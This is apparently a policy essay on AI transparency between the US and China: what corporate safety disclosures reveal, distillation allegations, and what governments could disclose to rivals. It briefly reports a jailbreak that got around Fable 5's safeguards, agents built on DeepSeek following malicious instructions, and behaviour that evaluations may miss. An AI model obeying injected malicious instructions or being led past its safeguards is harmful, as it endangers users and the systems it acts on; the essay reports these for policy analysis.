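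| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| A safety result that matched the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

A foreign official relying on published documents would have found a safety result on launch day for about one in every 95 releases. This count probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are on the releases that matter. The companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many must be small or specialized variants for which nobody would write a full safety report. The companies may also have tested privately. China already requires public-facing AI services to pass a government security review before launch, so Chinese officials may know a good deal that the public does not.

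Access to the models makes up for much of what the developers don't disclose. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assesses systems from seven of these nine developers, all but ByteDance and StepFun. This was possible because the companies offer the systems as open weights or through cheap paid access. *Red Lines* concludes that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It also reports that Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and is compatible with Huawei's chips. That compatibility matters to the US government because it restricts the sale of American chips to China.

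The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI did not need a Chinese safety report to learn this. In a later evaluation, according to Geopolitechs, it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

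The Commerce Department was slow to publish its assessments of Chinese models. When *Red Lines* appeared in June, the department had published only three, all of them weeks or months after the model's release and after its own technical work was complete. CNAS wants such assessments within 72 hours. American officials may well have known the results much earlier, but other governments and American companies had to run their own tests or wait for the department to publish.

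A more recent result suggests a smaller gap in cyberattack capability. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword cites an American developer's finding from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, but that ranking covers only open models and so doesn't confirm the comparison with Mythos. American developers also have a commercial interest in Washington taking their Chinese competitors seriously. Still, anyone who doubts the result can download the weights of Zhipu's model and repeat the tests on it, which Zhipu can't do with Mythos.

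Open weights reveal less about what a company kept back. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, appeared on October 23. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot made the weights public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

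A foreign tester with those weights can check the 81%, but the 90.5% appears only in Moonshot's own account. The higher figure matters more to a ministry because it suggests that a Chinese company was able to build a stronger model than the one it released. If the figure is accurate, China as a whole can reach at least 90.5%. Retraining the public version on attack material might recover some of the difference, but a tester would have to know to try it.

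Even with the weights, testers also can't rule out behavior that appears only in circumstances they didn't think to create. The House committees warn that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Chinese companies may release fewer weights in future, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. For now, the United States probably still has better evidence about China's models than China has about America's, even though American companies publish far more.

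### What distillation has given away

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarizes similar allegations of distillation that the three leading American developers made against Chinese companies in February 2026. OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Google described similar attempts against Gemini.

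On April 23 the White House also accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale". *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) quotes both the accusation and China's denial. In November the House committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

China rejects all of these claims. On April 24 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop what he described as technological coercion (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In the summer, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened unspecified sanctions over intellectual property theft, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures".

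*Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, also accuses the American government of hypocrisy for blaming China for distillation while letting American companies distill Chinese open models. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers have mostly released those models under licenses that permit wide use, whereas the American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A stronger charge is that American laboratories trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it.

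How much China has gained is uncertain. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, accepted that there is strong evidence of distillation. She said it can speed up or replace some stages of training, mainly by supplying training data, but cannot copy a whole model. On public evidence, she thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and she warned against policies that assume Chinese advances depend solely on theft. The House committees make the stronger claim. They received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know more, but outsiders can't assess that evidence.

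Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, although the United States had some 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power in 2025 and China had 14%. Distillation could explain how Chinese companies stay so close with about a fifth of the computing power, but so could smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and good engineering. Probably all of them contribute.

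Access to models has almost certainly helped Chinese developers more than published safety documents have. The companies' allegations are about outputs, and no company has accused a Chinese laboratory of building anything from a system card. A Chinese magazine for company founders made a similar point in April, in a passage translated by ChinaTalk. It warned that if American companies stopped selling their best models, laboratories that trail them would lose the chance to distill those models and would also struggle to find out how they solve problems. It did not suggest that documents would fill the gap.

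But documents are harmless in this respect only because companies edit them. Toner notes that the most valuable research secrets often fit into a few sentences. One such sentence could be worth more to a competitor than millions of chatbot exchanges. For this reason, Anthropic left the advances behind Mythos Preview's sudden improvement out of the model's card. Thieves have therefore gone after material companies never meant to publish. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many about the company's AI chips.

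Toner lists what she would like companies to share, including test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how much of their own research AI now does. She finds little overlap between this list and the trade secrets worth stealing. Like Bommasani and colleagues' test for whether publication is harmless, her comparison covers commercial harm but not how a rival government might react.

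### Did a published document change any government's policy?

The evidence that a company's publication led a government to act is good when the government acted soon afterward, referred to the publication's subject, and had no better source. It is weaker when officials had private information or when other events could explain their actions. By this standard, only a few actions can be traced to a company's publication with much confidence.

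| Government action in 2026 | Evidence that a company's publication prompted it |
|---|---|
| Singapore warns operators of critical infrastructure, April | Strong |
| European Commission seeks access to Mythos, from spring | Strong for the request, but it led to no new law |
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs, April | Weak, because officials probably knew beforehand |
| United States and China put AI on their summit agenda, April–May | Moderate at best |
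| China's security minister names Mythos as a threat, September | Moderate, and a warning is not yet a policy |
| United States threatens sanctions over distillation, July | None found; it followed the release of a Chinese model |

Singapore is the clearest case. Its Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Asia Regulators Raise Scrutiny on Banks Amid Mythos AI Fears* (2026) reports that the advisory warned of similar risks without naming the model. Asked about Mythos, the country's financial regulator said it was working with the agency to strengthen the defenses of banks and other critical operators. The agency also sent formal notices asking boards and senior managers to reassess their security. These measures were modest, mostly advice to patch software faster. No public report places Singapore's government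 among the first recipients of the model.

American officials also met with banks, but they had very likely heard from Anthropic before it published its card. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, records that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of major American banks behind closed doors on April 7 and 8. Anthropic published the card on April 7, and officials of that rank could hardly have read it, grasped its importance and gathered the bank chiefs within hours. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, may have drawn on both public and private information. He warned on April 14 that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and financial regulators later received a briefing at his request, but the British government also had access to the model.

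The effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. On April 24 an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, after nearly two years without official talks on the subject. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos was a very important reason, but admits that its argument rests on fragments of information. It also gives another plausible reason, which is that Washington had come to believe China was only months behind and wanted it to adopt similar controls. American officials knew about Mythos privately in any case, but the announcement may have let both governments discuss the danger in public without revealing anything of their own.

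A document's effect is also hard to separate from that of the decision it announces. Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos was news in every capital. Most of the officials quoted here refer to that decision or to the model's general abilities, and none of their quoted remarks cites a particular test score. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* credits the model's potential for cyber havoc, rather than anything in the card, with pushing the White House toward what amounts to licensing.

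There is little evidence of a change in policy in China. The internet regulator released a new AI governance framework the day after Chen's article, but the framework is guidance without legal force, and work on it must have begun before the article appeared. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) describes officials meeting Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting access to their models. The meetings took place while Mythos was in the news, but the timing is little evidence that Mythos prompted them.

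The most concrete Chinese reaction came from the company DeepSeek, which its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had always financed himself. Yang, Liu and Osawa report in The Information, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, that the preview of Mythos changed his mind about outside investors. DeepSeek went on to raise $7.4 billion.

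## Working out what a further state disclosure would cost

Companies have already shown rival governments a good deal of American AI, so a government deciding whether to reveal one more fact should count only the harm that this fact would add. Let *H* be the total harm a country suffers from what its rival knows. The marginal cost of disclosure is then

*H*(public facts plus the new fact) − *H*(public facts).

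Two invented cases show how much this cost can vary. In the first, the state fact alone would cost 5, the companies' public facts alone cost 6, and both together cost 7. Revealing the state fact now costs 7 − 6 = 1, because the rival could already work out most of it. In the second, the state fact and the public facts would each cost 2 alone, but both together cost 9. Revealing the state fact now costs 9 − 2 = 7, although it would have cost only 2 if the companies had published nothing.

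Corporate openness therefore reduces the harm added by a state disclosure only where the company's facts and the state's overlap, so that together they do less harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Where the facts are more useful together than separately, openness increases the added harm. An official who looks only at the total harm may refuse to reveal an overlapping fact that would add just 1 unit. Another who judges a combining fact by itself may approve it, expecting 2 units of harm when it would add 7.

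The calculation should also include what the rival has learned from spies, even though the disclosing government can't list it. Officially revealing a fact that spies have already stolen does little harm, but it confirms that the rival's source was right, and the rival may then put more trust in everything else that source has reported.

### Which AI facts overlap and which combine

General statements about capability mostly overlap with what companies publish. The US government would reveal almost nothing new by confirming that Mythos Preview exists, since Anthropic has described the model and China's minister of state security has named it in print.

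Facts that identify a cause or a place tend to reveal more when combined with what is already public. If an official named one of the secret advances behind the jump in capability that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview, a foreign laboratory would know which experiments to run first. The name would be much less useful to a laboratory that didn't know how well the technique had worked. Permits and satellite photographs show where large data centers are, so a statement that the military runs its models at a particular site would give an attacker a target. The same statement would do little harm if nobody could find the building.

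More detail on the same subject can turn a disclosure that only overlaps with public information into one that combines with it to reveal something new. A national total for computing power, rounded to the nearest million chips, repeats what outside analysts can already estimate. A breakdown by site and customer would let a rival government connect electricity use, building permits and company contracts that it can't connect now.

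Research on military secrets helps explain what makes a fact harmful to disclose. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) found that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could be duplicated and if the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt.

Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines very well and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed it anyway, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted radio calls between Soviet air defense forces to prove that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and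 changing their procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

By these two tests, the existence of an American cyberattack model is a good candidate for disclosure, since more than one company has built such a model and a rival can't patch every program it uses. The specific flaws the model has found are a bad candidate, because a vendor can fix a known flaw in days, at almost no cost, and the attacker can then no longer use it.

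Green and Long are mainly interested in states that want to impress a rival. A state that wants to reassure a rival usually has to reveal its limits, which can be as sensitive as its strengths. It might have to admit, for instance, that its army has bought an advanced model and can't get it to work, and allies and domestic critics would hear this too. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), responding to Green and Long in *Correspondence*, also raised the risk of technological diffusion. This may be the larger worry for AI, because a fact released to calm Beijing also reaches every other government with a laboratory, and more of them could then imitate the technology.

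### Whom a rival would believe

If a disclosure does the state little harm because the rival already knew the fact, it may not change the rival's mind about anything. To be worth making, a disclosure has to tell the rival something new that the rival will believe.

Companies' disclosures are more credible than a government's because California and the European Commission can fine companies for false statements, and investors can sue them. No court can penalize a government for misleading a rival.

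These penalties support only what a company says about itself. A company can't speak for a classified program, and it may not know that one exists. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that states unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centers may also keep them out of classified research. Even a state with no secret program would then be unable to prove it. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the leading models, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. A rival can therefore learn something from where those people work. But an intelligence agency that only adapts a company's finished model doesn't need to hire them.

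A suspicious rival may also doubt that American authorities would punish a company for a lie that served American interests. The European Commission's penalties are more convincing here because it can fine both American and Chinese companies.

A government can try to earn trust by first disclosing things its rival can check. Suppose an honest government always tells the truth and a dishonest one lies in a fifth of its statements. Ten statements that turn out to be true then multiply the odds that the government is honest by 1.25^10, or about nine. But a dishonest government would tell the truth wherever it expected the rival to check, and then the ten statements are almost no evidence of honesty. The record is stronger evidence if the rival can secretly confirm facts that the discloser thought were safe to lie about, so espionage can make a government's honest statements more believable to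 its rival.

### Why proof costs more than a statement

A government can make up for its lack of credibility by letting the rival look for itself, but the rival may then see more than either side intended. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. Let *t* be the chance that monitoring detects a violation. An agreement has to satisfy two conditions:

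*t*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>.

The lower limit is the least monitoring that deters cheating. It rises if the inspected state could arm quickly or gain a lot by doing so. The upper limit is the level beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep to the agreement. If the inspecting state needs an 80% chance of catching violations, but the inspected state is safe only up to 60%, there is no agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military use besides violations, there would be no upper limit and the two states could always find a deal.

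Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programs, which required inspecting his palaces and the security office that had hidden the programs. That office also protected Saddam's life, and Washington was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at exactly these sites. American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide, but it had suspended the programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman even say that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between proving disarmament and keeping Saddam safe. That is hard to establish for a war with several causes, but in the captured recordings they cite, Saddam's officials do discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

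A state can resist disclosure to hide a weakness as well as a strength. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerous level, and Britain was safe only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

In all these cases, the harm from disclosure depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place as the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm to a country's security when civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press has already reported much of what inspectors would see. This is the best scholarly support for the claim that corporate openness makes state disclosure less harmful. Most American AI is in commercial data centers, and the companies have published a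 lot about it. Openness also lets the rival detect more on its own, so it needs less help from inspectors.

AI is also hard to inspect in other ways. Coe and Vaynman note that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because they are large and don't look like civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose model is an extreme example, since the same file can be used to write a sales letter or attack a power station. Training such a model is hard to hide, like building a warship, because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett. Running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few chips, which could be in any military building. A rival could therefore verify the size of a training run while exposing few of the other side's secrets, but to verify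 how an army uses the model, it would have to inspect almost everywhere.

Clever design can widen the gap between the two limits. In its first negotiations with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. In the later talks it proposed intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a comparable idea for data centers. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

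### Five things a government could disclose

The ratings in this table are judgments about the United States in late 2026, with China as the reader.

| Possible disclosure | Overlap with public facts | Added harm | Added reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | Large | Low for a total, high for a list of sites | Low |
| Danger thresholds | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Evaluation results on released models | Large | Low for scores, high for classified tests | Low |
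| Size of the lead in unreleased models | Small | Moderate to high | High if the lead is short and China believes it |
| Military uses | Almost none | Low for general rules, high for details | High, but very hard to verify |

**Total computing capacity.** China can already estimate this from chip sales, power supplies and company spending. An official total would narrow the estimate without changing any decision in Beijing, because China already knows that it has less computing power and roughly how much less. Disclosing the government's share of that capacity would be more reassuring, if the share were small, because outsiders can't see it. But Barnett expects states to resist including chips in sensitive military data centers, which are the chips a rival worries about.

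A government could disclose its danger threshold, the point at which it would keep a model off the market or warn another government about one. Companies have published their own thresholds, so it could use existing terms. The main harm is that a rival would learn how far it can go before Washington reacts, and might stay just below that point. The benefit is that both governments would know what a warning means, which they may not know now. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A threshold is also easier to believe than a claim about secret capability, because the rival can see whether the government acts on it.

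**Evaluation results on released models.** Anyone with access to a released model can test it, so publishing official scores does little harm. It also does little to reassure other governments, since nobody is planning a preventive war over a product that is already on sale. The scores may even exaggerate what a country can do. Holmes (2020, *Article Review 145*), reviewing Green and Long's article, recalls that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because their missiles and guns stood on deck, while the Americans hid better weapons inside the hull. Benchmark scores are similarly easy to display. Publishing classified test questions about nuclear or biological weapons would do more harm, because the questions show what a government considers the difficult steps in making one. For ordinary tests, sharing methods would be more useful than sharing scores, because each side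 could then interpret results that the other's companies have already published.

A government afraid of losing the race most wants to know **the size of the lead in unreleased models**. Company records support a guess of two to four months between the best internal and public models, but they don't set an upper bound. If the true figure is three months, disclosing it could rule out the fear of a rival two years ahead. China would also learn how close it is, which might encourage it to spend more on catching up. If the true figure is much longer, disclosing it would confirm the fear and show Chinese intelligence what is worth stealing. Washington may not know the figure for every company and has an incentive to understate it, so a number without evidence would not be very convincing. A broad range, such as "less than six months," would be less risky than an exact number. But it would need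 regular updates, and after a year of updates, missing one would alarm Beijing more than if Washington had never published any.

The public record contains very little about military uses of AI. A state gives away almost nothing by announcing a general rule. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The promise reveals nothing about any weapon, but it is also nearly impossible to check, because a single software setting may determine whether a system needs human approval. Details that would make the promise convincing, such as which systems choose targets and how long an officer has to object, would also show an enemy how to confuse or outrun those systems.

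Corporate openness most reduces what a state would lose by disclosing computing totals and test scores, but these disclosures would reassure a rival least. It does little to reduce the loss from disclosing the two subjects that a frightened rival cares about most. Thresholds are the best subject to disclose, because the state would lose little and the rival would still learn something new.

### When disclosure alarms the rival

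Critics of disclosure can fairly object that the calculation assumes the truth is reassuring, when a true statement about a powerful technology may be frightening. In Patell and Guest's preventive-war model, this objection holds when the rival expects to lose more by waiting than by going to war, because it then attacks.

Measure everything as a share of what defeat would cost the rival, and let war cost 10%. The rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the American lead is short, in which case waiting carries an expected loss of 5%, and a 30% chance that it is long, in which case the expected loss is 30%. If Washington stays silent, the rival has to go by the average:

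0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%.

That 12.5% is more than the 10% the rival would lose in a war, so it attacks if Washington stays silent. If Washington reveals how long the lead is and the rival believes it, the rival attacks only when the lead is long, and the chance of war falls from certainty to 30%. Now suppose the rival would lose 15% in a war. Silence then keeps the peace, because 12.5% is less than 15%, but disclosure leads to war in the 30% of cases where the lead is long.

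Disclosing the lead therefore helps when a rival is already close to attacking, but is risky when the rival isn't. China seems not to be close, since the harshest response to Mythos that officials in Beijing reportedly considered was economic sanctions.

Silence has its own risks, though. If a government would willingly announce a short lead, a rival will take its silence as a sign of a long one. Companies will also keep publishing whether or not Washington speaks, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A government should therefore count only the alarm its own statement would add, just as it counts only the added harm. Confirming a capability that has already alarmed the rival adds little, and the same statement can include something the company could not have said, such as a limit on how the military will use the model.

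Timing affects how a rival interprets a disclosure. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three situations in which states reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a dangerous standoff, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A government that has seen others use revelations this way might take even a well-meant disclosure as a threat if it came during a dispute over Taiwan. The same disclosure would be less alarming in a routine exchange during a quiet month.

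### Exchanging information in stages

A staged exchange lets each government reveal a little, see what it gets in return, and stop if the other side cheats. On paper, Washington and Beijing have begun one. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it would meet by November. The Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, but its announcement otherwise closely matches the American one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. In each, the governments promise talks about risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

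On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are methods rather than results, so sharing them would be among the disclosures that give away the least. None of the announcements mentions verification. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he seems unlikely to offer anything that gives much away.

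Academic proposals go much further. Belfield's proposal starts with what each government requires of its own companies, such as risk assessments before large training runs and reports on how data centers use their chips. An international agency would then build on shared evaluations and agreed safeguards, monitor whether countries follow them, and only at the end try out audits and inspections of data centers. Countries would join because only members could import the most advanced chips.

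This gradual approach reduces how much each new stage reveals, because the stage before it has already made some of the same information public. Its incentive, access to American chips, looks weaker than it did in 2024, since a country determined to do without those chips will not open its data centers to get them. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip China could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind.

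*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes building up in stages, but toward a much stricter regime. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks, but accept it because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

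| | US-China talks | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Avoid misunderstandings and accidents | Harmonize national rules | Stop progress toward superintelligence |
| Information exchanged | Incident alerts, testing practices | Evaluations, then compliance with safeguards | Location and use of nearly all AI chips |
| Verification | None announced | Trial inspections in the last phase | Central to the agreement |
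| Main cost to secrecy | Very low | Low at first, then rising | High |

Disclosing in stages is also risky, as the two invented cases show. A government might release a list of data centers one year, their power use the next and the names of their government customers in the third, and judge that each release does little harm by itself. The harm would come with the last release, when a foreign government could combine all three. Before starting, officials need to estimate the harm from everything they might eventually reveal, in the order they expect to reveal it, and update the estimate whenever a company publishes something new.

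### What commercial satellite pictures did for state secrets

Governments have faced a similar problem with spy satellites. For decades, a state that wanted to prove something with a satellite photograph had to reveal how good its satellites were. In August 2019, Trump posted a sharp picture of an Iranian launch site after a rocket exploded there. Amateur satellite watchers compared the shadows and viewing angle with orbits they had already worked out, and identified the American spy satellite that had taken it. Combined with the orbits, a picture that on its own showed only a damaged launch pad gave foreign governments a good idea of what a particular satellite could see.

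Commercial satellite pictures let governments support their claims while revealing much less about their own satellites. In August 2014 NATO published photographs from DigitalGlobe, an American company, to show that Russian artillery was operating inside Ukraine. Anyone could buy similar pictures and check them, so NATO revealed nothing about its members' satellites. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, newspapers around the world printed pictures of Russian forces taken by Maxar, which had absorbed DigitalGlobe. These pictures supported American warnings in a way that officials' word alone could not.

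The pictures showed the troops but not whether Vladimir Putin would order them to invade, and French military intelligence, among others, thought he would not. Chip counts and test scores similarly show what a country could do, but a rival's fear depends largely on what that country intends.

The comparison is weaker in two other ways. NATO used the photographs to expose somebody else, whereas a government that wants to reassure a rival has to reveal things about itself. And a buyer can check a photograph by ordering another from a different company, but outsiders cannot independently test a model that a laboratory keeps private.

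The United States let this trade grow but kept control of it. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a company needs a federal license to operate a private imaging satellite, and the government can order licensed companies to limit what they collect or sell when national security requires it, a power usually called shutter control. A 1996 law also forbids American companies to sell pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the same reasoning to its licensing rules. An American satellite now faces the lightest conditions if foreign companies already offer substantially the same pictures, and stricter ones if they don't. Both rules restrict a picture according to how much it would add to those already on the market.

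Officials have also controlled access to commercial images without a formal order. During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the government bought exclusive rights to one company's images of the country. In March 2025, it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing.

All these powers apply only to companies that need an American license or American money. By May 2026 the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite pictures that helped Iran strike American forces in the Middle East, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington could punish those firms afterward, but they held no American license that it could withdraw.

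## How governments have restricted what companies share

The US government limits satellite images through public statutes and licensing rules. It first restricted a frontier model in June 2026, through a private letter to one company, three days after that company released the model to the public. This timing seems to support the claim that corporate openness provokes restriction.

That depends on whether officials objected to what the company had published or to who could use its model. The table sorts the main 2026 measures by what they restrict.

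| What it restricts | Measure | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 12 to 30 | A way around the safeguards; possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| Access | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request | June 26 | A short-term step while officials worked out a review process |
| Access | Request to hold new models back from British testers | Reported September 24 | Secure American systems first |
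| Government tests | Classified benchmarks for cyberattack ability | Ordered June 2 | None given for the secrecy |
| Government tests | Refusal to release the framework for reviewing models | October 30 | National security, commercial confidentiality, legal privilege |
| Weights | Possible Chinese limits on open-weight models | Under discussion in July | Cyber and biological risks, according to outside researchers |

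None of these measures orders a company to shorten, delay or withhold a system card or a safety report.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

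Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that evening. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national used either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

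According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal basis was new in two ways. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk that a model might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the license requirement covered all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

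On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and he lifted the remaining controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), 18 days after they began. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

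### What the officials were reacting to

Officials and anonymous sources gave several explanations, all concerning who could use the model or how Anthropic handled the problem. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cited the jailbreak and said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

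Access to Mythos had also been expanding. It began in April with 12 partners, and about 40 American software companies soon joined them. Anthropic later gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, which it approved. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on reporting by the Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any basis for the suspicion. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

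Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, gave the most formal explanation. In House committee testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Jassy had called anyone. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said no such review was required.

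No official cites a system card or a benchmark score in any of these explanations. The timing also suggests that access to the model, rather than publication of its system card, triggered the controls. In April, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected partners. The US government imposed no export controls for the next two months. In June, Anthropic opened a restricted version to the public, and the government imposed controls within three days.

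The comparison is imperfect because relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. They had fought over a Pentagon contract, and the administration had then labeled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Officials might have phoned a company on better terms with Washington instead of sending it a letter.

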